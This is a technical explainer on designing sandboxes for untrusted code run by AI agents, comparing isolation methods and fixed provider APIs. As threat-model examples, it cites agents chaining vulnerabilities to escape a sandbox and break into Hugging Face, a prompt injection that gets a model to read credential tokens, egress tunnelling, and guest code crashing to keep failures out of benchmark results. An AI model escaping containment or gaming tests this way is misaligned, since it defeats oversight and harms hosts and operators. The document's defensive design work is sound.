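# Minimal-interface sandboxes for untrusted code: fixed provider APIs without live shells, port forwarding or arbitrary upload

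## Guest, host and the interface between them

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code that the owner of a machine does not trust. AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools) routinely need sandboxes because they run code as soon as they write it, usually before a person has read it. Some sandboxes can be accessed from outside much like a remote server, with a terminal, open network ports and unrestricted file copying. A minimal-interface sandbox allows only a short, fixed list of operations from outside.

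An agent asked for statistics on a table of figures can write a Python script and send it to the AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs code for agents. AWS's worked example does this in three requests, which write the data and script into a session, list the files to check that they arrived, and execute the script. AWS's reference page for these requests, *InvokeCodeInterpreter*, lists the only nine operations allowed: execute code, execute a command, read, list, write or remove files, and start, look up or stop a background task. The reply has fields for the script's normal output, error output, exit code (a number indicating success or failure) and running time.

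The *guest* is the isolated environment where the script runs, and everything inside it. The *host* is the machine and software outside the guest that the sandbox has to protect. A cloud server also runs other customers' guests, and a laptop holds its owner's files. The *provider*, here AgentCore, is the service or program that creates guests and operates on them for a caller. Its *control plane* is the software that authenticates the caller, checks the request and passes it to the right guest. The *guest agent* is a small program inside the guest that receives the request and starts the script. It is separate from the AI agent and contains no language model.

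*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the same parts in Lambda, the AWS service that runs customers' short functions. A frontend authenticates the request, then calls MicroManager, a process on the machine that will run the function. MicroManager passes the payload to a "shim" inside the guest, and the response returns along the same path. According to the paper, the protocol between MicroManager and the shim matters for security because it connects a control plane that serves all customers to a guest that belongs to one of them.

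### What the guest shares with the host

Programs access files, memory and the network through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kinds of isolation differ mostly in which kernel handles those calls.

A program in a Linux container makes its system calls to the host's kernel, which restricts what the program can see, caps its use of memory and processor time, and can refuse particular calls. Agache and colleagues cite a count of 224 distinct system calls for a typical Ubuntu installation, so a filter tight enough to put most of the kernel out of reach breaks ordinary software. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of roughly 340 calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). The calls it allows run in the same kernel code as those of the host's own programs, so one kernel bug can be enough for an escape. For this reason, *Containing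 the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a framework for securing agents on the container manager Kubernetes, recommends stronger isolation wherever agents run code they have generated.

A user-space kernel is one such option. The best-known example, gVisor, places a program called the Sentry between the guest's code and the host. The Sentry reimplements the Linux system-call interface in Go and runs as an ordinary process. According to gVisor's documentation, when guest code requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. Other requests, such as reading a file stored on the host, do require a host system call, but the Sentry makes that call itself, from a restricted set of about 70 by shayon.dev's count. An attacker would first need a bug in the Sentry and then a way out through that restricted set.

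A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices, built to start quickly. Code in the guest can use every feature of the guest's kernel without touching the host's. The host exposes only the processor's virtualization support and the virtual machine monitor, the program that sets up the machine and imitates its devices. Firecracker, the monitor AWS wrote for Lambda, imitates a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose monitor it replaced, offers more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for Firecracker.

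Language runtimes such as the Java virtual machine and V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) can run several programs inside one process and keep them apart. WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, restricts programs the most. A module cannot make system calls and can only call functions that the surrounding program provides. AWS ruled out language runtimes as the isolation method for Lambda because customers need to run arbitrary Linux binaries. Coding agents have much the same need, since they install packages and run compilers.

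Sandbox developers do not quite agree on how to rank isolation methods. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, an open-source sandbox for agent jobs, calls hardware virtualization with a small device model the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give each job its own machine. gVisor's *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself, since code that emulates a device can be more complex than a simple system call. Firecracker has very few devices, which is largely consistent with this warning.

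### Three interfaces

Everything above concerns the *machine interface*, which consists of the system calls and virtual devices through which guest code uses the underlying computer. Two other interfaces also cross the guest's boundary, and discussions of "sandbox security" often don't distinguish the three.

The *management interface* consists of guest operations, which are actions that can be requested from outside the guest and are done in or to it, such as running a command, reading a file or shutting the guest down. *Egress* is network traffic that the guest starts towards the outside, such as a package download. In the AWS case, a script uses the machine interface when it opens a local file and produces egress when it contacts a website. The agent uses the management interface when it requests a file in the session.

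Tracekit Box separates the host from the interface. Its guests are Firecracker microVMs with no network card, and they reach the host only over vsock, a socket device that links a virtual machine to its host. The host serves three ports on it. Port 1024 carries the host's requests to the guest agent: execute, compute the changed files, handle files, and shut down. Port 1025 carries the guest's outbound connections to a proxy on the host, which allows or blocks each one. Port 1026 delivers the start-up configuration once and then closes.

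Interfaces are better distinguished by which side starts the exchange and what the other side can request than by the transport they use. All three of those ports run over one virtual device, and in Lambda the control plane communicates with the shim over an ordinary TCP/IP connection through the guest's network card.

A *fixed provider API* is a management interface that offers a closed list of guest operations with defined inputs, outputs and limits, and no general-purpose channel. A provider can put one in front of a container, a gVisor sandbox or a microVM. It can shrink one part of the *attack surface*, meaning the operations, channels and data through which an attacker can affect a system. It does not repair a weak kernel boundary or restrict egress beyond what the network rules already do.

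Three operations that many sandboxes offer are absent from the strict form of the design:

- A *live shell* is a two-way stream that stays open between a user's terminal and a shell in the guest. SSH, the standard protocol for remote logins, is the usual way to get one.
- *Port forwarding* makes a network port in the guest reachable from outside, or an outside port reachable from the guest.
- *Arbitrary upload* lets the caller place any bytes at any path in the guest at any time. The narrower substitute is *staged input*: files that the caller declares when the provider creates the guest, and that the provider delivers in a fixed way.

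Real products tend to meet the definition of a minimal interface only in part, as AWS's nine operations do. The list is fixed and none of the operations opens a terminal, but the write operation accepts a path and contents from the caller at any point in the session, which is close to arbitrary upload.

### Commands still run

A sandbox with no live shell may still run shell commands. Reading "no live shell" as "no shell commands" makes the design look both safer and less useful than it is.

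Crabbox, a tool that copies a project into a remote sandbox and runs commands there, shows that a sandbox can run general commands without SSH access. For CubeSandbox, one of the sandbox services it supports, Crabbox lists SSH as unavailable but general commands as available through the Linux shell bash. It treats E2B, a company that rents out microVM sandboxes for agents, the same way. According to E2B, Crabbox uses the service's operations for creating sandboxes, uploading files and running processes instead of SSH. Crabbox's SSH and remote desktop commands do not work with E2B, but it can run a test suite there.

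A command that arrives this way can do anything a typed command can do, including delete every file in the guest, compile an exploit, or start a second program that starts a third. Ghosh states that Tracekit Box approves the command the host sends but not each process that command then starts. The microVM is responsible for containing those processes.

A provider without a live shell replaces the open stream with *bounded execution*: it runs one command with a time limit and an output limit, then returns the output and the exit code. AWS's service overview, *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, gives a default execution time of 15 minutes, which customers can extend to eight hours. Even with a long time limit, each request has a beginning, a defined content and an end, and the control plane can check it before anything happens in the guest. With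 a live shell, the control plane approves a connection, and the keystrokes and screen output that later pass through it have no such structure.

### Who the attacker is

The threat model for these sandboxes assumes that code in the guest is hostile. In *SideKernel*, a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, Prasakis (2026) treats the agent itself as the adversary and assumes it has full privileges inside the sandbox. The assumption is the same whether someone hid instructions in a web page that the agent read (prompt injection) or the model produced a destructive command unaided.

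Sandboxes often give the guest full privileges deliberately. In Docker Sandboxes, Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside a microVM so that it can install packages and run its own containers, and names the microVM as the primary trust boundary. AWS took a similar approach with Firecracker well before coding agents were common. One of the project's stated tenets is that customer workloads are considered both "sacred" and "malicious".

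An attacker who controls the guest also controls the guest agent, so any response over the management interface may be forged, including an exit code of zero or a directory listing. Ghosh treats the guest kernel and every byte from the guest agent as attacker-controlled. The host software in Tracekit Box therefore rejects messages above 1 MiB, parses the rest strictly and checks file paths itself. A fixed list of operations does not prevent forgery, but it limits how many kinds of response the host must parse.

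The risk from a misled AI agent also depends on where the agent runs. In SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, the agent runs inside the guest, so a misled agent attacks from within. In the AWS example, the agent runs outside and sends requests in, so a misled agent can misuse the management interface as a legitimate caller. Ghosh also covers this case. When an agent on the host creates guests through Tracekit Box, its requests can narrow the settings the operator fixed beforehand, for instance by allowing fewer websites, but cannot widen them.

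Prasakis divides the edge of the sandbox into two boundaries. The *south boundary* covers everything passing between the sandbox and its host. It protects the host's files and running programs, and the threat runs only from the sandbox to the host. The *north boundary* covers communication with every other machine, on the local network or the internet. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and outsiders from an agent that uses the sandbox as a base for attacks, so the threat runs both ways. To show how hard the north boundary is to secure, Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that chained several vulnerabilities to get from their sandbox to the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

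Egress belongs to the north boundary. The machine interface and the management interface both lie on the south boundary, and either can fail without the other. SideKernel, for example, has a microVM's kernel boundary, but for convenience it mounts the user's current directory in the guest and makes any port that opens in the guest available on the host. Prasakis acknowledges that the agent can therefore destroy whatever is in that directory and offer a malicious service to programs on the host. The agent can do either without exploiting a flaw in the virtual machine monitor.

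## Why designers remove operations

Designers keep the management interface narrow because every operation adds code that parses data from the guest, state that the provider must track, authority that an attacker can misuse, and behaviour to log. Conveniences like SideKernel's shared directory and exposed ports add all of these, even if no customer uses them.

Most of the reasoning for removing operations dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for building secure computer systems. A comparison with newer lists, including one from a textbook that Saltzer co-wrote, appears in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Three of the principles matter most here: economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple), least privilege (give each program and user only the privileges the job needs) and complete mediation (check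 every access to every object).

### What each operation adds

Unni (2026), in *Sandboxing AI agents*, builds a microVM from scratch and shows the effect of adding a single channel. The first guest adds 2 and 2 and stops. It has no screen, keyboard or network, so the host can learn the answer only by reading a processor register after the guest has halted. Unni then lets the guest write a byte to a virtual port. Each write interrupts the guest and returns control to a loop on the host, which prints the byte, so the host now contains code that handles data the guest chose.

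A loop that prints one byte is easy to get right, but a directory listing, with its names, sizes and links, needs a parser, and a compressed archive needs a larger one. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted such code to be small because ordinary use does not reveal security flaws. A developer who lists a thousand well-formed directories will never trigger a bug in the code that handles malformed ones. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only when the code is small.

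State causes trouble when two parts of a system have inconsistent information about it. shayon.dev describes a flaw from January 2024 in runc, the standard program for starting containers. runc left a file handle open when it passed control to the container, and code in the container could use that handle to reach the host's files even though the container's restricted view of the filesystem was intact. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, all race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the order of two nearly simultaneous actions. They let containers write to protected paths on the host.

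Opportunities for such disagreements grow faster than the number of operations. Five operations form 10 pairs, and eight form 28. Most pairs are harmless, but the provider still has to work out what happens if a caller deletes a guest during an upload, or if a forwarded port stays open after its guest is gone.

Least privilege concerns the authority an operation needs. Code that forwards ports must be able to open ports on the host, and an attacker who takes over that code gains the same ability. Granting one permission also tends to grant others. In an example from shayon.dev, a developer needs one administrative permission to set up a second sandbox inside a container. Docker's privileged mode grants that permission, but it also switches off the system-call filter, the limits on all other administrative permissions and the isolation of devices. Despite the added sandbox, shayon.dev judges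 the result arguably weaker than an ordinary container.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation calls for systems to check every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A live shell works in roughly this way, because the control plane approves it only once. Bounded execution lets the provider check each command afresh and log it separately.

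A closed list also fails more safely when its designer makes a mistake. It follows the principle Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses anything not explicitly allowed. If the list omits something useful, a developer will probably complain the same day, whereas a dangerous omission from a blocklist may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. The entries have to be operations, though, because a list of permitted shell commands is nearly unworkable. Unni points out that the number of possible commands grows rapidly with their length, and that "good" and "bad" commands may not have a clear definition.

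### Measuring the attack surface

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) gives a way to measure a system's attack surface. It covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use to send data into the system or get data out of it. *Methods* are the parts of the system's code that receive or send data. *Channels* are connections such as network sockets. *Untrusted data items* are stored data, mostly files, that both the system and the attacker can read or write.

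The paper calls a plain count of these resources naive, because some are far more dangerous than others. Each resource instead contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege with which the code runs, and effort depends on the access rights the attacker has to acquire first. With *d* for damage potential and *e* for effort, the attack surface is three separate sums:

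⟨ Σ *d/e* over methods, Σ *d/e* over channels, Σ *d/e* over data items ⟩

The numbers for *d* and *e* come from the judgement of whoever does the measuring. For the mail server Courier, Manadhata and colleagues set full administrator privilege at 5 and access without a login at 1. They found 56 methods with that combination, which contribute 56 × 5/1 = 280. A rival server, Cyrus, scored lower on methods and data items but higher on channels. (The paper prints a total of 522 for Courier's methods, although the terms it lists add up to about 474. Cyrus, at about 384, is lower either way.)

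The same arithmetic works for sandbox providers. In this invented example, Provider A offers five bounded operations, and Provider B offers the same five plus a live shell, port forwarding and upload. The weights are also invented. Damage potential is 1 for code that can affect only one guest, 3 for code that can reach all of one customer's guests, and 5 for code with administrator rights on the host. Effort is 1 if code in the guest can already send data to the resource, and 4 if the attacker must first steal a caller's credentials. Every channel and data item has a damage potential of 1, which Manadhata and colleagues suggest as an option after a survey left them unsure how to rank protocols and file types.

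| Resource | Offered by | Damage | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Methods* | | | | |
| Create guest | A and B | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Run command | A and B | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Read file | A and B | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Get status | A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Destroy guest | A and B | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Open live shell | B | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Forward port | B | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Upload file | B | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
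| *Channels* | | | | |
| API endpoint | A and B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Host–guest socket | A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shell stream | B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Forwarded port | B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| *Data items* | | | | |
| Saved command output | A and B | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Staged input | A and B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Uploaded files | B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Provider A's attack surface is ⟨9.50, 1.25, 1.25⟩ and Provider B's is ⟨18.75, 3.25, 1.50⟩. B has 60% more operations than A, but its methods score is almost twice as high. Port forwarding accounts for more than half of that increase, because its code has administrator rights on the host and takes data directly from the guest. Upload adds much less, since on these assumptions only someone with a caller's credentials can start an upload.

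Other weights would change the totals, but B would still score higher than A on all three sums, because B offers everything A offers and each extra resource adds a positive number. Manadhata and colleagues make the same observation about the mail servers' channels, since Courier's were a subset of Cyrus's.

Comparisons between systems with different lists of methods are much less stable. The paper also measured two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, with 107 and 109 methods. ProFTPD scored lower than Wu-FTPD under one set of weights (about 350 versus 445) but higher under another (about 1,785 versus 1,672). The metric therefore firmly supports removing an operation and changing nothing else, but gives weaker support for removing upload and then making "run command" accept much larger inputs to compensate.

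Some evidence supports the choice of factors in the ratio. Of the 20 experienced system administrators surveyed, 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. In 202 observations from Microsoft security bulletins, severity ratings tended to be higher for flaws in more privileged code and lower for flaws that required greater access rights. Manadhata and colleagues did not test whether systems with larger totals suffer more attacks, and left that to future work.

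The Sasser worm exploited an interface that anyone could call on Windows 2000 and Windows XP. On Windows Server 2003, only local administrators could call it, and the worm did not affect that version. Microsoft had kept the interface but made it harder to reach, which is sometimes a reasonable alternative to removing it.

### Systems that left things out

Linux's seccomp strict mode is about as narrow as an interface can get while remaining useful. A process that enters it can make only four system calls: read, write, exit and sigreturn (which resumes a program after it has handled a signal). The kernel kills the process if it makes any other call. The process cannot open files in this mode, so it has to open any it needs beforehand.

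The original seccomp mode allows so few system calls that it suits only programs that do nothing but compute, which are rare. The later version, seccomp-BPF, lets developers write their own filters, and Docker's default filter allows most calls. Supporting ordinary software creates pressure to allow more calls.

Firecracker applies the same idea to virtual hardware. It offers only a few devices and, according to shayon.dev, intentionally omits support for adding processors to a running machine and for giving a guest direct use of a physical graphics card. The stated goal is to minimize attack surface and memory footprint. Cloud Hypervisor, a rival monitor, supports both features, which help with build jobs that need more processors partway through and AI workloads that need a graphics card. AWS could leave them out because it built Firecracker for small, short-lived functions. Speed was another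 motive, since a machine with few devices starts quickly, in about 125 milliseconds by Unni's figure.

AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines for processing sensitive data, have no interactive access, no persistent storage and no external networking. An enclave communicates only with the server that launched it, over a local socket. Even an administrator on that server cannot log in to the enclave.

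Apple explains in unusual detail why it left a shell out of Private Cloud Compute, the system it introduced in 2024 to run large AI models on servers for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Cloud administrators normally keep SSH or something similar for emergencies. Apple concedes that the access controls on such logins may be well designed, but says it is "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits on them while they're in active use". An administrator backing up a failing server could copy users' data by accident, and ransomware groups try to steal administrators' credentials because of the access they provide.

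Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no remote shell, no interactive debugging and none of the tools that debugging would need. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, so a shell could not have loaded anything else, but Apple's engineers left it out because open-ended access would still provide a broad attack surface. They also left out general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave a server, so the staff who run the service get a small, fixed set of operational data.

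Apple kept to this when it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the core requirements as exactly the same, and Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists "no privileged runtime access" among them. A large service can apparently operate for two years without a shell on its servers, though Apple has the advantage of knowing every program that runs there.

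These precedents protect different sides of the boundary. Seccomp and Firecracker protect the host from the code inside, which is the main purpose of a sandbox for untrusted code. Nitro Enclaves and Private Cloud Compute protect the data inside from people outside, including administrators. That protection does not transfer well to a sandbox with a general "execute" operation. A caller who can run any command can read every file in the guest, so removing the shell does little to keep them private from that caller. Apple's argument about limits during active use still applies, because a provider can cap the time and output of each request.

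### Objections to counting operations

A short list of operations can still include a very broad one, such as starting a shell. Unni's company runs its coding agents in Firecracker microVMs, each with a guest agent that accepts a handful of request types, including running a command, checking status, shutting down and StartShell.

The metric deliberately leaves out code quality, which also matters. In the worked example, "run command" scores 3 whether or not its programmer remembered to check the length of the guest's reply. If each carefully written operation independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, ten of them have a 40% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A single careless operation with a 50% chance of a serious flaw is riskier than all ten together. These percentages are also invented, but they show how a provider with five operations could be easier to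 break than one with fifteen.

This objection limits what a count can prove, but it is a weak reason to keep operations nobody needs. Designers rarely know in advance which piece of code has the flaw. Manadhata and colleagues argue that since any system's code probably contains vulnerabilities, it is prudent to choose the smaller attack surface. A shorter list also leaves more time to review each operation, which should lower the 5%.

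The "execute" operation is a harder problem for the argument. A command can write files, start a server or launch an interactive program inside the guest, which raises the question of what the provider gains by not offering upload, port forwarding or a shell.

Defenders of the narrow design reply that the effects of "execute" stay inside the guest, which the provider can throw away. Unni is content to let an agent delete every file in its sandbox. Live shells, port forwarding and arbitrary upload reach outside the guest, respectively to a user's terminal, a network, and the provider's own code for handling paths and file contents.

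The reply works best for port forwarding, because a command cannot make a port reachable from outside without support from something outside the guest. It works fairly well for live shells. It is weaker for upload, because a command can create the same file, and omitting upload removes only the provider's own file-handling code. "Execute" also reaches outside the guest, because its output returns to the provider.

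The reply also depends on the provider restricting egress. shayon.dev warns that code which cannot escape its sandbox can still use an ordinary web connection to send out every secret it can read. Code in the guest can also open such a connection to a cooperating machine outside and run a live shell or a forwarded port over it. If a provider drops port forwarding but leaves egress open, it removes its own forwarding code from the attack surface, but an attacker in the guest can still build the tunnel.

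## How a fixed provider API works

A fixed provider API has to check requests going into the guest, because a misled agent can misuse them, and replies coming out, because hostile code can forge them.

### One request from end to end

The caller is usually a *harness*, the program that runs an AI agent. It sends text to the language model, receives a tool call such as "run the tests", and passes the call to a sandbox. *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes a harness that stays on the developer's infrastructure and sends the sandbox only commands, code and file operations.

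The control plane first authenticates the caller and looks up its permissions. AWS has a separate permission for each management action on its Code Interpreter, so a program can be allowed to start sessions but not to delete an interpreter. All nine guest operations go through one action, InvokeCodeInterpreter, so that permission alone cannot let a program read files without also letting it execute code. Google's arrangement is coarser. According to the documentation of ADK, its agent toolkit, a single role lets an agent create, list and delete sandboxes and run code in them.

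The control plane then validates the request before anything reaches the guest. AWS returns different errors for malformed requests, nonexistent sessions, conflicts with other requests, and callers that send requests too fast. The sandbox component of iii, an open-source engine that starts microVMs, also checks the requested image (the disk contents from which a guest boots) against an allowlist, and an empty list blocks every image. By default, it allows 32 guests at once, four simultaneous commands in each, and five minutes per command. If a caller asks for an hour, iii shortens the limit to five minutes. Commands are capped at four because a default guest has 512 MB of memory, which four simultaneous package installations could exhaust.

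A valid request goes to the guest agent, often over vsock. Unni describes a guest agent that starts as the microVM's first process. Every message on its socket begins with the message's length, so the receiver knows how many bytes to read before parsing.

The guest agent starts the command as a new process and collects its output through a pipe. Strands Agents and AgentCore both run each command in a fresh shell, so a change of directory does not carry over to the next command, though files do. ComputeSDK is a library that puts many sandbox services behind one interface. According to its documentation, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, AgentCore kills every process a command started, including background jobs, when the call ends. Longer jobs need AWS's separate background-task operations.

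Before returning the result, the provider cuts any output that exceeds its limit and adds its own measurements, such as the running time. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, limits command output to 10 MB and file reads to 100 MB by default, according to Inspect's *Sandboxing*.

Finally, the provider completes a log entry with the caller, the guest, the operation and the outcome. Developers can search Inspect's log for commands that never finished, because it records the start and end of each command separately. A provider that logged only completed requests would have no record of a request that crashed it.

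### Timeouts and dead guests

If a provider waits 30 seconds and receives nothing, the command may be slow, the guest agent may have crashed, or the connection may have dropped. Inspect's *Sandboxes*, the guide for people who write sandbox providers, defines three labels for a timeout:

- "command": the command ran past its deadline.
- "no_response": the command had its own deadline, but the provider's later wait for an answer also expired. The command may still be running.
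- "unknown": the provider cannot tell, for instance because one timer covers both the command and the connection.

The distinction matters to Inspect's users because coding benchmarks usually count a program that runs too long as a wrong answer. Without the labels, a network fault would lower a model's score.

Retrying after a timeout is risky, because a command that adds a line to a file may add it twice. Inspect allows providers at most two retries, each with a timeout of at most 60 seconds, and callers can request no retries. A caller may also create a second guest if the reply to its first request is lost. AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession* lets the caller attach a unique token to the request, and AWS ignores any later request with the same token.

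Callers can also crash and leave guests running, so iii removes a guest after five minutes without activity. It gives a busy guest longer, up to the idle limit plus the maximum command time plus one minute, or 11 minutes by default.

### A minimal set of operations

Five operations are enough to run an untrusted job. The example specification below is stricter than most real products, but many of its limits and errors have counterparts in iii, Inspect or AgentCore.

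| Operation | Inputs | Outputs | Limits | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Image; name, size and hash of each input file; names of output files; memory | Guest ID | Approved images only; caps on memory, lifetime and number of guests | Unknown image; cap exceeded; boot failure |
| Stage an input | Guest ID; declared name; content | Confirmation | Once per name, before the first command; size and hash must match | Undeclared name; mismatch; too late |
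| Execute | Guest ID; program and arguments; time limit; output limit | Exit code; normal and error output; running time; truncation flag | 300 seconds; 1 MiB per output stream; one command at a time | Guest busy; timeout; no response |
| Read a named output | Guest ID; declared name | Content and size | 100 MB; ordinary files only | Missing file; wrong file type; too large |
| Stop | Guest ID | Confirmation that the virtual machine has ended | Safe to repeat | Unknown guest |

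The hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. It lets the control plane approve and log the exact contents before any of them enter the guest.

The caller stages or reads a file by giving a name, not a path, and the provider uses one fixed directory for inputs and another for outputs. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes a looser version of the same idea. A "manifest" lists the files, repositories and storage that a new workspace should contain, and its entries cannot use absolute paths or leave the workspace with "..".

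"Execute" takes a program and a list of arguments. The guest agent can pass these straight to the operating system, so a semicolon in a filename remains part of the filename. The list format prevents accidents like this but does little against an attacker, who can still get a shell by naming bash as the program.

iii offers 16 operations, ten of them for files, including search, find-and-replace and changing permissions. A shell command could do all of this, but the dedicated operations return structured results, which are easier for an AI agent to use. They also give the host more formats to parse.

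### A worked example

A caller has a file of 1,000 customer orders and a script that finds orders without a postcode, prints their row numbers and writes the same list to a file. The names and values here are invented, and the output limit is 40 bytes so that the shortened reply fits on the page.

The caller first creates a guest and declares its files:

```json
{"op": "create", "image": "python", "memory_mb": 512,
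 "inputs": [{"name": "orders.csv", "size": 48210, "sha256": "9f2c..."},
            {"name": "check.py", "size": 371, "sha256": "04be..."}],
 "outputs": ["missing.txt"]}
```

```json
{"ok": true, "guest": "g-7f3a"}
```

Two "stage" requests deliver the contents of the declared inputs. The caller then runs the script:

```json
{"op": "execute", "guest": "g-7f3a",
 "argv": ["python3", "/input/check.py"],
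 "timeout_ms": 30000, "output_limit": 40}
```

The postcode column happens to be empty, so the script prints every number from 1 to 1000 on its own line, 3,893 bytes in all. The provider keeps the last 40:

```json
{"ok": true, "exit_code": 0, "timed_out": false, "duration_ms": 412,
 "stdout": "91\n992\n993\n994\n995\n996\n997\n998\n999\n1000\n",
 "stdout_bytes": 3893, "stdout_truncated": true, "stderr": ""}
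```

Truncation splits the number 991, leaving "91", which looks like a valid row number. A caller that ignored the truncation flag would report ten missing postcodes instead of 1,000.

Inspect's built-in providers also keep the end of the output, but they report success with no such flag. The documentation warns callers who parse structured output such as JSON that overflow raises no error. It recommends writing large results to a file and reading the file, because Inspect does raise an error when a file exceeds the limit. Tailscale's *Sandbox reference* documents a notice, "output truncated (exceeded 1 MiB)". A notice helps a person or a language model reading the output, but if it appears in the output, any program in the guest can print the same words. A separate field that the provider fills in avoids this problem.

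Keeping the end of the output is useful because test programs tend to print their summary last. But the host then has to receive and discard everything before the final 40 bytes, unless it relies on the guest agent to truncate the output. A host that keeps the beginning can stop reading at the limit.

The caller now reads the complete list by its declared name. The content is in base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as plain characters, and the visible part decodes to the numbers 1, 2 and 3 on separate lines:

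```json
{"op": "read", "guest": "g-7f3a", "name": "missing.txt"}
```

```json
{"ok": true, "size": 3893, "content_b64": "MQoyCjMK..."}
```

A "stop" request ends the virtual machine and discards its disk. The provider's log retains an entry for each request, including this one for the command:

```json
{"time": "2026-10-07T09:14:03Z", "caller": "agent-12",
 "op": "execute", "guest": "g-7f3a",
 "argv": ["python3", "/input/check.py"], "outcome": "exit 0",
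 "stdout_bytes": 3893, "stdout_truncated": true}
```

If the guest had died during the command, the caller would have received an error with no exit code:

```json
{"ok": false, "error": "no_response", "command_state": "unknown"}
```

### Why replies are untrusted input

The provider itself can determine the running time, the number of bytes received, and whether it truncated the output. Hostile code in the guest can forge the other fields in the reply.

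A four-byte length field can specify a message length of up to 4,294,967,295 bytes, about 4 GiB. The host should check this length against a fixed maximum before reserving memory for the message. Otherwise, a few messages that specify very large lengths could exhaust its memory.

**Encoding.** A program can print bytes that are not valid text. Inspect lets a provider either replace them with a placeholder character or raise an error. iii includes a file's text directly in its reply only if the file is under 1 MiB and valid UTF-8, and otherwise sends the bytes through a separate channel. The harness usually passes text to a language model, so valid text can still do harm. It may contain a prompt injection, which checks on length and encoding will not catch.

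Names and links in a directory listing can lead the host to files the caller never meant to touch. *Manage Sandboxes*, NVIDIA's guide to its OpenShell sandboxes, describes a download command that refuses any source outside the guest's workspace, even one reached through a link.

**Exit codes.** An exit code is evidence of success only when the caller has reason to trust the program. Untrusted code could also manipulate the timeout labels. If a benchmark drops every attempt labelled "no_response" as an infrastructure failure, code that was about to fail a test could crash the guest agent and keep its failure out of the results. The Inspect documentation does not discuss this case, but it follows from assuming that the guest is hostile.

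### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how the company arrived at a very small interface for a service that runs long agent tasks for customers. Originally, the harness, the session's log and the code written by Claude (Anthropic's model) shared one container. If the container failed, the session was lost, and if it stopped responding, engineers had to get it working again.

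Anthropic's engineers could watch a stream of events from the container, but a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in that stream. To find the cause, someone had to open a shell inside the container, but the container often held user data, which made the shell hard to use. Anthropic says this "essentially meant we lacked the ability to debug".

Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and made the container a tool that the harness calls with `execute(name, input)`, which returns a string. If a container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. If Claude decides to retry, a call to `provision({resources})` sets up a new container from a standard recipe. The session log is also stored outside the container, so a replacement harness can read it and continue from the last recorded event. Engineers no longer have to repair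 individual containers. Files that existed only in the dead container are presumably lost, so any work that can't be repeated has to be saved elsewhere.

Credentials were another reason for the change. In the shared container, an attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment variables. With the tokens stored there, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered tokens with narrower permissions but was wary of guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token, so it decided to keep tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

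For most external services, the tokens are now stored in a vault, and a proxy outside the guest attaches them to each call. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token to clone the repository during setup and configures git so that Claude can push and pull without handling the token. The post does not explain where the token is stored for those later pushes and pulls. If it were in git's ordinary configuration file, any code in the guest could read it, so the design depends on storing it elsewhere.

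Responses also start sooner because the harness no longer waits for a container before it calls the model. Many sessions never need a container. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

Security was therefore only one of several motives. `execute` has two inputs, but the name can refer to any tool, including tools that Anthropic has not built yet. It becomes a fixed provider API only if the operator also fixes the list of names and what each one accepts. The plain string it returns has no separate field for an exit code or a truncation flag, so any such information has to share the string with text from the guest.

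### How current interfaces compare

The table covers operations in each documented interface as of October 2026. "Any time" means the caller can add files after the guest has started running code.

| Interface | Create | Execute | Read files | Add files | Live shell | Reachable ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Managed Agents | `provision` | `execute` | Through `execute` | Resources at setup; edits through `execute` | No | No |
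| Inspect | `sample_init` | `exec` | `read_file` | `write_file`, any time | Optional login | Through container settings |
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | `StartCodeInterpreterSession` | `executeCode`, `executeCommand` | `readFiles` | `writeFiles`, any time | No | No |
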